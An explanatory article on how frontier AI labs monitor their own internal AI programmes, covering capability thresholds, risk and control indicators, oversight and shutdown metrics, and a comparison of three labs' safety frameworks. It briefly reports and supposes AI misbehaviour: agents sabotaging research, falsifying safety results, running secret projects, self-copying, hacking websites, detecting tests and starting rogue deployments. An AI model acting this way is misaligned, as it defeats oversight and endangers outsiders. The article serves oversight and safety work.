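# How an AI lab tracks its own programme: capability thresholds, dangerous-capability results and the ability to shut systems down

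## Why does a lab need to watch its own AI programme, and not only the models it releases?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These labs sell access to their models, but they also use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before anyone outside has access. To know how much danger its work creates, a lab therefore has to assess the models it is training and those its staff use, as well as those it sells, along with the safeguards around all of them.

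### From training to release

A new model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict a huge amount of text. Further training, called post-training, turns the network into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called snapshots. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which evaluators use to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Once a snapshot works well enough, staff start to use it. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, and it often happens before or without public release.

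Anthropic set out the dates for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a major model. Early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before it let staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In tests the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and on 7 April Anthropic released it to a small number of partners, for defensive security work only. For six weeks, then, only the company and its testers had the model. With GPT-4 the wait was longer. OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*

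Labs use some models internally without ever releasing them. Anthropic disclosed one, called "Model 2", in August 2026. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Checks that begin at release miss the models a lab keeps internal, and labs have several reasons to hold a model back. Safety testing takes time. Rivals can train their own systems on a public model's outputs (distillation), while a private model gives its owner a head start in research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release.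 Another reason now is fear that a model is too unsafe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it.

### What can go wrong before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has argued that testing a product before sale, as car and toy makers do, suits powerful AI poorly. The main danger from a car or toy falls on the customer, but merely possessing an AI model or using it privately can endanger people who aren't customers. Thieves may steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An employee may misuse the model. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging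 research or copying themselves off the company's machines. A test shortly before the public launch comes too late to address these risks, so METR asks labs at a minimum to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also notes that a company can end the risk from using a model by no longer using it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, described how agents might sabotage a lab once they do much of its research. Agents that generate training data could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the next model. Agents that run safety experiments could falsify the results, and agents with access to computing power could secretly run their own projects on the company's servers. The damage could outlast the model that caused it by passing into its successors. *Internal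 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of release, so decisions that no outsider can examine determine which systems become public, and when.

Internal use may be less risky than public release in one respect, because employees are far fewer than the public and the company knows who they are. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that internal models might run with fewer safeguards and less testing than released ones, but acknowledged that this was speculative because outsiders could not see how labs used them. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use is evidence that at least one lab has since tightened its practice.

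But the disclosures of 2026 also made the worry much less speculative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed to 141,006 occasions in an Anthropic evaluation when the AI had unintended open internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the July 2026 incident at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that recent high-profile incidents at the two companies involved models that were not publicly deployed, so rules tied to public deployment do not cover such risks. Clymer and colleagues described the same gap in government testing in April 2025. At the time, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before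 external release and had no way to track models used internally.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also paused its higher-risk training environments on pre-release models for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

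### Indicators, thresholds and frameworks

To watch its AI programme, a lab needs indicators, which are quantities it measures repeatedly because they carry information about risk or about how well a safeguard works. Examples include the share of hacking exercises that a model completes and the share of agent activity that a monitoring system covers.

Many indicators come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. A safety framework is the published policy that contains these thresholds and promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists seven titles that companies use for it, including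 "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework".

A capability threshold can matter well before a model is released. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work because its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later the company announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold. It said it would still release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

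### Pairing the danger with the safeguard

A capability threshold alone does not specify how good the safeguards have to be. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrowed an answer from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The lab first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. In aviation, for example, the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

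The lab then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable stand-in for how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well the safeguards work. Both have thresholds, and if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its own. If the lab cannot get the safeguards to that threshold, it pauses development until it can.

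Here is one pair, with every number invented. A lab tolerates at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model for a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Its KRI is the share of tasks that the model completes in a hacking test. Experts work through the ways such an attack might unfold, and estimate that a model scoring 50% would, with no safeguards at all, bring the yearly chance to 20%. The KCI is the share of malicious requests that the safeguards block. If the risk falls in proportion to the requests blocked, then

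yearly risk = 20% × (1 − share blocked)

and the lab stays within its tolerance only if the safeguards block at least 95%. So a KRI of 50% calls for a KCI of 95%. Testers measure 96%, and work continues. The next model scores 70%, and for that score the experts put the yearly chance without safeguards at 50%. Now the safeguards must block 98%. The 96% that was good enough before leaves a risk of 2% a year, twice the tolerance, although the safeguards are no worse than they were.

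According to Campos and colleagues, once a lab has fixed any two of its risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third follows. If a lab's safeguards can block no more than 96% of malicious requests, it can accept only a model whose risk without safeguards is 25% a year or less. Campos and colleagues expect that labs will usually derive the KRI threshold from the other two in this way, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

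The proportional assumption fails if a patient attacker can rephrase a request until it gets through, and the experts' 20% estimate could be far off. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. In early 2025, they also found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a risk tolerance. Even so, the scheme requires a lab to write down its assumptions and measure its safeguards as carefully as its models.

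A lab can easily neglect to monitor its own programme. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for 133 million conversations between contractors and the models over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A simple control indicator, the share of all traffic that passes through the filters, would have revealed the gap, provided that it included contractor traffic.

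### Early signs and late ones

Indicators can also be leading, changing before the event that worries the lab, or lagging, changing after it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's scores on AI research tasks as a leading indicator, because high scores suggest that the model could take over work people still do. The rate of defects in AI-written code is a lagging indicator, because a lab can count defects only after someone finds them, and by then the code may have been in use for months.

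A lab needs both leading and lagging indicators. Defect counts describe real work but arrive late. Test scores arrive earlier, but the tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as unclear goals and long projects. Chan and colleagues therefore caution that the scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far off it is. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on the event it is compared with. Research-task scores come before the automation of a job but after the training run that produced the ability, and Bodkin and colleagues class even these as lagging.

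A published assessment can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report judged the danger from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees and covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Staff began using the much stronger Mythos Preview the same month. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR recommended more leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time (roughly, how little computing power a given result takes) and spending on the inputs to research.

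### Why the numbers belong in one place

In a large company, different groups tend to hold these measurements, and each group can find its own tolerable. Evaluators have the test scores, and the security team has the list of incidents. The engineers who run the computing clusters know what agents have permission to do, and research managers have some idea how much AI-written code people still read.

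Chan and colleagues give an example of two trends that are more worrying together: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions rises, and so does the rate of defects in AI-generated work. Alone, the increased use might only mean that the tools have improved, and the higher defect rate might only mean that reviewers have become more thorough. Together, they could mean that the company is relying on AI for its most important decisions while the AI is making more mistakes.

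Two measures of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Model 2. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz reads as about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone who saw only the index would have taken Model 2 for a minor update. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

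Other industries keep a risk register for this purpose. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers maintain one as a "central repository" that lists each risk with a named owner, its level before and after safeguards, its key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs), and a plan of action. A lab can apply the same idea to its whole programme by keeping every indicator in one internal record, with its date, model version and owner. The dates and versions matter because two numbers can be meaningfully combined only if they describe the same system at the same time.

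Campos and colleagues intend the register as a tool for all employees, but Chan and colleagues point out that detailed results from tests of oversight can reveal specific ways to attack it. A lab may therefore have to show all staff the totals and share the breakdowns with only a few people. It would also have to keep the breakdowns from the AI agents that now do much of its work.

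## Which indicators belong in one central record?

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities", which AI would search for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or models. But a complete log of what every agent did last week does not show whether agents are becoming harder to supervise, so someone still has to choose which indicators to track. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some frontier companies track indicators of how far AI has automated their research, but that coverage is "incomplete and uneven".

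*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, has the most detailed catalogue. It proposes fourteen metrics, sorted by whether a lab collects them through experiments, staff surveys, monitoring of daily work or organisational data such as budgets. Someone who opens a central record will usually want to know instead what the models can do, whether any of it is dangerous, how much of the research AI now does, whether people can still check that work, what has gone wrong, and whether the lab could stop its systems. None of the fourteen metrics covers weapons, attacks on outsiders or shutdown.

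### What the models can do

The easiest metric to collect is performance on tests of AI research work, such as writing software, replicating papers and picking ideas worth testing. Labs already publish many of these scores. Where testers know how long each task takes a person, Chan and colleagues also want the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Scores can be too high if test questions have leaked into the training data, and they vary with the software around the model. Tests can also saturate, which means that models score too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Chan and colleagues note that even the tasks behind METR's time horizon can saturate, although METR designed them to avoid this.

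In a more demanding experiment, the lab gives the same research tasks to AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. If a mixed team does best when the person's job is to check the AI's work, human oversight is still improving the results. The lab learns nothing about oversight if the person and the AI simply divide the tasks. It has to recruit skilled researchers and set the rules of collaboration in advance. Results are hard to compare from year to year because they depend on whom the lab recruits.

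Compute efficiency is the yearly percentage fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. A lab can estimate it roughly from existing data, but an accurate figure may require training extra models that the lab will never use. The metric does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or larger scale. It also does not measure the best achievable score, which could stay at 75% while the computation needed to reach 50% falls every year.

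### Whether any of it is dangerous

To track dangerous capabilities, a lab needs measures beyond the fourteen metrics. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends biological, chemical and cyber tests, with results compared with those of publicly available models, because an internal model adds danger only to the extent that it exceeds what anyone can already use. It also recommends controlled trials of how much a model helps people with weapons-related work. These trials take a long time, so a lab needs to repeat them only after a significant advance. The record should show each score beside its capability threshold and a lower alert threshold, set so that safeguards can be ready before the model reaches the capability threshold.

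The risk from a model can also grow while the model stays the same. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* therefore includes external indicators, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models or new tools that make existing models more effective.

### How much of the research AI does

Staff surveys are easy to run. Researchers estimate how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Their answers are subjective. Novelty can inflate them, while people who have grown used to the tools may undervalue the help. Researchers may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

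Time tracking avoids some of this. Software classifies what researchers do on their screens and reports the share of time spent on each activity. A move from writing code to directing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. The lab must build the software and address employees' privacy concerns, and the software still won't capture mental effort or thinking away from the desk. A change in company priorities can also shift how people spend their time.

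Three other metrics come mostly from data that a company already holds:

- Headcount covers the number and seniority of researchers on each team, along with how widely their performance varies. Personnel departments have the numbers, but performance is hard to standardise. A fall in headcount suggests automation, but a rise doesn't rule it out, because human work can become more valuable while a few steps still need people.
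- Compute distribution is the split of computing among pretraining, experiments, internal use of models, service to customers and other activities. Labs track computing closely for cost reasons, so the main work is labelling it consistently. Market conditions and efficiency gains can change the split without any change in automation.
- Capital share is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. It takes only simple accounting, but chip prices and large training runs also move it.

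*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests more direct measures, including the number and length of experiments that agents run, the share of code changes that AI writes, and the kinds of research problem that staff delegate. Delaney and colleagues would add the fraction of engineering tasks in the company's own codebase that a model can solve, which public tests may not reflect. They concede that this is hard to define, since a lab must decide how much human help a model can get and still be credited with solving a task.

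### Whether people can still check the work

Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics relate to the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams. Staff record whether AI proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A lab could add the questions to its sign-off forms, but it must first define which decisions count as high-stakes. Researchers may also understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

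A permission list states which actions AI may take and what approval each one needs. It is fairly easy to compile, since any lab that uses agents has already had to decide these things. But practice may differ from the list if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

Oversight red-teaming tests the safeguards directly. The lab instructs a model to sabotage experiments or plant backdoors in a replica of its research environment, then measures the share of attempts that its oversight systems catch. Building a realistic replica is hard, and the result doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Delaney and colleagues also ask for the false-alarm rate of AI monitors, which is essential because a useless monitor could catch every attack by flagging everything.

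Misalignment evaluations test for the model's own tendencies, such as sabotage, cheating on tasks and pretending to share its developers' aims. Many labs already run them. Their main weakness is that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a model may behave worse in real work than its results suggest.

The most laborious oversight metric is a retrospective on defects. A lab samples AI-generated code changes, analyses and training logs, and records who reviewed each one, what defects emerged, when they emerged and how severe they were. Splitting the results by level of review helps show whether the work needs more oversight than it used to, because defects have become more common among outputs that received the same review as before, or whether the lab has cut its oversight by letting reviewers skip more outputs. Even with this split, checks designed around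 human mistakes may miss the kinds that AI makes.

### What has gone wrong

The remaining metric in the catalogue is the number and severity of incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research work. For each, the lab records the task, the model, how the lab discovered the incident and whether the behaviour seemed goal-directed or just came from a misread instruction. The monitoring infrastructure this requires can be expensive to build. A count of zero is also easy to misread, because it may mean only that nobody noticed an incident. Anthropic discovered the unintended internet access only by searching old records, and until then such a count would not have included it.

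Delaney and colleagues recommend a low bar for recording odd behaviour, so that the record includes warning signs before anyone has confirmed misalignment. They also include breaches of security rules by employees and contractors, whether or not anyone meant harm.

### Where to start, and why to combine

Chan and colleagues advise companies to focus on relatively neglected metrics. To see whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research, a lab can split its test scores and staff surveys by type of work. For oversight, they suggest starting with the decision survey, time tracking and permission lists. For automation itself, the simplest choices are headcount, compute distribution and capital share. Incident counts take somewhat more effort, and defect retrospectives take the most.

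The advice isn't fully consistent. It lists the decision survey among the "most feasible" starting points for oversight, but the survey's detailed entry rates its feasibility only "low to moderate". None of the recommendations include the metrics for compute efficiency, misalignment evaluations or oversight red-teaming. Misalignment evaluations may be missing because labs already run them. Leaving out red-teaming is stranger, since a lab can't interpret a low incident count without knowing how much its monitors catch.

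Chan and colleagues also want companies to read metrics together because one metric can help explain a change in another. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on salaries and other research costs, so its capital share is 75%. A year later, computing costs $12 billion, other spending is unchanged, and the share is 86%. The lab may have used agents instead of hiring more employees, or it may have paid for one much larger training run. Compute distribution helps distinguish the two, because the share of compute spent on internal use of models would grow in the first case and the share spent on pretraining would grow in the second.

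Even combined metrics can be misleading. AI could do nearly all research tasks while one human step, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of progress. Automating that step might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

### What a list for outsiders adds

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, approached the problem from outside the lab. Their paper, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, contains fifteen questions in four categories:

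- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few research benchmarks, and how much internal computing they use.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards exist, how the lab has stress-tested them, and how the models score on misalignment tests.
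- Governance: who has access, which uses the lab forbids, which behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond.

The questions cover any model that does sensitive work such as research, evaluation or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. The same scope makes sense for a central record, since a public model can still damage the lab's research when the lab uses it internally.

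This list covers safeguards and access more fully than Chan and colleagues do, and it includes jumps in areas such as cyber-offence. It has much less on the effects of automation. It omits staff time, headcount, capital share and compute efficiency, and includes defect counts only as a possible later addition. Many of its questions also call for descriptions. A regulator can fairly ask "What safety mitigations are in place", but a lab can track the answer over time only by turning it into a number, such as the share of agent activity that its monitors cover.

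If developers will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four topics: the behaviours developers monitor and their planned responses, the capability gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments are running at any one time.

### The missing measure

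Neither Chan and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues ask for a measure of shutdown. The nearest item is the question about planned responses to concerning behaviour, which a lab could answer with "we would stop the model" without ever having timed how long that takes. Delaney and colleagues' guide also lacks a shutdown measure.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez argues that a stop button also needs someone with the authority to use it, and rules about what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts.

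A lab can already measure part of its ability to shut systems down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven models by inserting a verifiable shutdown request into recorded agent runs and checking whether the agent complies. A lab could repeat this test with every new model. But a compliant model does not help if the order never reaches it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not to make them highly robust. A lab that stops only the agents on its own list would miss these, so the number of running deployments matters more than its low priority for disclosure suggests. A lab also needs drills that measure how many running agents a stop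 reaches and how long it takes.

### A minimal record

The table below is a synthesis of these sources, none of which presents it in this form. The intervals, owners and warning signs are suggestions that a lab would have to adjust to its own structure. Charnock and colleagues propose reports every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes first. Some numbers in an internal record need updating more often, because agents can do a great deal of work in 90 days.

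| Indicator | Unit | How often | Owner | Change that should prompt a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and research capability | Capability index; time horizon at 50% and 80% success | Every model in internal use | Evaluation team | A jump above trend, or a test near its maximum score |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly % fall in computing for a fixed score | Quarterly | Pretraining research lead | Faster improvement with no known cause |
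| Dangerous capabilities | % of tasks completed, by domain, next to the best public model | Before wide internal use and after major updates | Dangerous-capability team | A score at the alert threshold, or a wider gap over public models |
| Internal AI use | % of computing that internal agents use | Monthly | Computing manager | Growth much faster than customer use |
| Speed-up from AI | Self-reported %, by team | Quarterly | Research operations | Capabilities teams gain more than safety teams |
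| AI in high-stakes decisions | % in which staff adopted AI advice nearly unchanged | At each decision | Research leadership | A rising share, or no named human reviewer |
| AI permissions | Number of sensitive actions that need no approval | Monthly and at each change | Security team | Any addition to the list |
| Human review of the training pipeline | % of changes that an expert reviewed | Weekly | Engineering lead | A falling share |
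| Defects in AI work | % of sampled outputs, by severity and level of review | Monthly | Quality reviewers outside the producing team | More defects at the same level of review |
| Monitoring | % of agent activity covered; % of staged attacks caught; false-alarm rate | Coverage daily; tests quarterly and with each new model | Internal red team | Any gap in coverage, or a lower catch rate |
| Subversion incidents | Number by severity; days until detection | Continuously | Incident response team | Any severe case, or slower detection |
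| Shutdown compliance | % of test runs in which the agent stops | Every model in internal use | Alignment evaluation team | Any refusal, delay or workaround |
| Shutdown reach and speed | % of running agents stopped; minutes from order to last stop | Quarterly drill | Infrastructure and security leads | Any agent missed, or a longer time |

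## How are capability thresholds set, and what follows when one is crossed?

The capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish are mostly descriptions in words, not scores such as 80% on a hacking test. The companies write them by starting from a disaster and working out what abilities a model would need to cause it. For example, under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities that would make one of them possible.

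OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets criteria for which abilities need thresholds. The ability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these criteria, but persuasion does not.

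OpenAI has no threshold for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, though this is the ability that bears most directly on stopping a system. The company puts it on a separate list of research topics because it considers its account of how the ability would cause harm too immature. Google DeepMind comes closer to a threshold, with a lower-tier "tracked" level. This level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

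### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The table shows its condensed wording alongside version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026).

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
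|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | *Known weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. *New weapons:* can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. | *High:* gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Also covers nuclear and radiological threats. |
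| Cyber | None of the four thresholds covers it. | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. *Critical:* creates working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
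| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. | *High:* has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, for several months. | *Acceleration:* its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. *Automation:* could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. |

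The companies agree most about biology. All three are concerned about people who could not build a weapon unaided, and they measure the help a model gives against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because successive models could each add only a little danger over the one before, but a great deal in total.

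The labs' thresholds differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI describes tasks that testers can ask a model to perform. Google DeepMind describes severe harm, which no test can show without further assumptions about who would attack and how well the defenders would respond. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to security partners in April 2026, although none of its four thresholds required it to.

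The thresholds for AI research differ greatly, though they may look alike. Anthropic illustrates what it means by doubling the pace with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, a ninefold "effective" increase. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is much easier than doubling the pace of progress, since more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power.

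OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires progress to be five times as fast. Anthropic's example baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so five times that pace would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, in a year. If automation tripled a lab's pace of progress, the lab could be past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of OpenAI's speed test. Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on how that company interprets the word "substantially" in it.

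### What each company promises

OpenAI requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. For cyber, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

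Google DeepMind's main conditions apply to deployment. If a model reaches the biological or cyber threshold, the company may release it only after judging, based on a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument with supporting evidence. The company does not require this judgement for internal use or further development. For the AI research thresholds, it also requires the judgement for high-risk internal use, since a model that does research can cause harm without being released.

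Google DeepMind also recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for models at the biological or cyber threshold, level 3 for models that accelerate research, and level 4 for models that automate it. But the company may accept weaker security if, for example, that security matches what others apply to similar models.

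Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. For known biological weapons, it promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which include automatic filters, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Its plans and recommendations differ most on automated research, where it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. This would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development, test its models' alignment and publish the findings with external review.

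Anthropic defends this change from its earlier policy by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting such competitive constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would break, but raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

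The other two companies also let their rivals' actions affect their own decisions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can count the weaker protection of a rival's public model as a reason why its own release adds little risk. Each allowance is reasonable for a single decision, but if every lab measures itself against the others, standards can fall without any company choosing to lower them.

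### Thresholds on risk and thresholds on capability

All these thresholds are defined by capability, at least in form. A risk threshold, like a risk tolerance, instead limits the probability and severity of harm. Risk can differ even when capability is the same, because a model is more dangerous when anyone can use it than when only ten vetted researchers can.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to avoid and a company that states a risk threshold has to defend how much harm it will accept. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push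 risk above that level, and rely mainly on those capabilities when they make decisions about a particular model.

The calculation might go like this, with invented numbers. A company decides that its model may add at most 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. It estimates

expected extra deaths = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

Experts predict two serious attempts a year, and 5,000 deaths if one succeeds. The model may then raise an attacker's chance of success by at most one percentage point, which would add 100 expected deaths a year (2 × 0.01 × 5,000). Evaluators can turn that limit into a capability threshold, such as a certain level of performance by novices using the model in a laboratory trial.

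If the experts should have predicted ten attempts, however, the limit drops to 0.2 percentage points. An estimate this sensitive to one assumption is a poor basis for a hurried release decision. It is more useful for setting the threshold beforehand, when outsiders can challenge the assumptions and the company can add a margin for error. Multiplying probability by harm also hides a choice about how to weigh catastrophes. A certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected number of deaths, but a society might well fear the second more, which is a reason to state probability and severity separately.

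The three companies have partly followed this advice. OpenAI quantifies the severity of the harm but not the probability it would accept, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds refer to expected harm, which is a measure of risk, but give no figure for it.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the same weakness across the industry. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

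Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall by copying one another. However, every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

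The scores describe the companies' documents, and a company may do more or less in practice. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgement. They took their ideal from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which three of them had helped to write, so the scores partly measure agreement with their own proposal. The study predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts, but neither text includes a probability in the thresholds above, so the finding about risk tolerance probably still holds.

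The companies argue that they should describe thresholds in words because they do not know enough to set precise ones. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. OpenAI treats test results as indications, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

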